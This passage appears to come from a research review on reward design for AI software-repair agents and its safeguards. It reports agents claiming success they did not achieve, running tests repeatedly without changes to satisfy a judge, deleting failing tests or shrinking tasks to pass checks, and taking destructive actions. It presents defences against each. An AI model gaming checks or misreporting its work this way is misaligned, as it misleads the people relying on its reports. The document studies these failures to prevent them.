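In an early trial of Autopilot, the program produced correct work on two of four tasks, but its 15-minute deadline passed before the final test had run, so it never reported success. Under a reward for verified completion, both runs would have received nothing, and an agent trained on such runs might learn that careful work isn't rewarded. Reserving time for the final test would have prevented this.

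The fourth design applies the success floor to verified success, not to the agent's claims. In Deng's experiment, StateFlow claimed success in 53% of its runs but succeeded in 28%. A floor of 0.50 on claimed success would treat that agent as compliant and raise the penalty on its calls. The same floor on verified success would treat it as non-compliant and lower the penalty. It would also reject Autopilot as tested, which rarely made false claims but completed no software repairs. The router of Bhatti and colleagues shows that training can keep graded accuracy above a floor, though the router makes only one choice per question. Liu's margin is a related test, but it compares two finished systems and doesn't guide training.

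These designs address different problems, so a developer can use several together. Requiring a minimum level of verified success for each class of tasks discourages the agent from giving up on hard ones. The penalty k discourages false claims, and training can adjust it like any other multiplier until false claims fall below a chosen rate. A separate allowance for checks keeps the cost penalty from eliminating the checks that both depend on. Training one agent with all of these parts, and a copy with only the cost penalty, would show whether the parts work together.

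### When agents learn to game the check

Once a check affects the reward, an agent can gain by passing the check without doing the work the check was meant to ensure. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from software repair. Its training method divides each run into stages, such as finding the fault and testing the repair, and rewards the agent for reaching each stage's goal. A language model judges some of the goals. If a goal calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest, the agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge may accept that as effort. The paper presents this as a behavior that training may produce, and doesn't report how often it happens.

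They respond in two ways. First, simple programs look for suspicious tool calls, including immediate repeats and commands that do nothing. These programs can only subtract reward, so the agent can't earn any by satisfying them. Second, the stage rewards are small compared with the reward for the outcome, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A failed run that satisfies every stage scores −0.8, while a successful run that satisfies none scores 0.5, so running tests for show can't make a failed run score higher than a successful one.

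The stage rewards also apply only to groups of runs at the same task where all runs fail or at least 75% succeed. A cost penalty under GRPO does the most damage largely in these groups, so a well-designed stage reward could protect useful checks there. It could also make gaming easier, because the outcomes in these groups give little or no signal to correct a mistaken judge.

An agent may also shrink the task until its work passes. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by finalizing the list of affected items before the agent proposes a repair. If an item later disappears without evidence that it was completed or replaced, it still counts as a defect. In the auth.ts repair, the same principle would prevent the agent from passing the test suite by deleting the failing test. Tests that the agent can't see or edit offer similar protection.

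Li and Shi argue for penalising particular bad actions that software can recognise with certainty. In their view, it is often hard to tell whether an agent is making progress, but easy to tell that it has deleted a database or called a customer outside business hours. They trained a 4B model on command-line tasks with an added penalty for destructive commands. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 per run to 0.66. Productive actions rose from about four per run to about 13, so the agents did not become passive. Success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between training runs. Both rates are so low that the experiment can't show whether the penalty would reduce success in a more capable agent.

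They draw four rules from their experiments:

- Penalise a specific action, never a lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the correct action early in training, and that software can verify it without a learned judge.

The third rule conflicts with the approach of Wang and colleagues, who give no positive reward for individual tool calls. In one of Li and Shi's illustrations, running the tests earns a credit, which an agent could collect with empty test runs. Yet when Li and Shi removed such credits in their experiments, agents learned the desired behavior more slowly and less reliably. A compromise would be to give the credit once per edit, and only for a test that runs the changed code.

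The first rule is awkward for completion checks because skipping a test is an omission, but it can still apply to the agent's claim of success, which is an action. Software can detect when an agent claims to be finished but hasn't run a test since its last edit, and can penalise that claim without judging whether the work is correct. The agent could still satisfy the rule with a test that checks nothing, so the final reward would have to depend on a separate test that the agent doesn't control.
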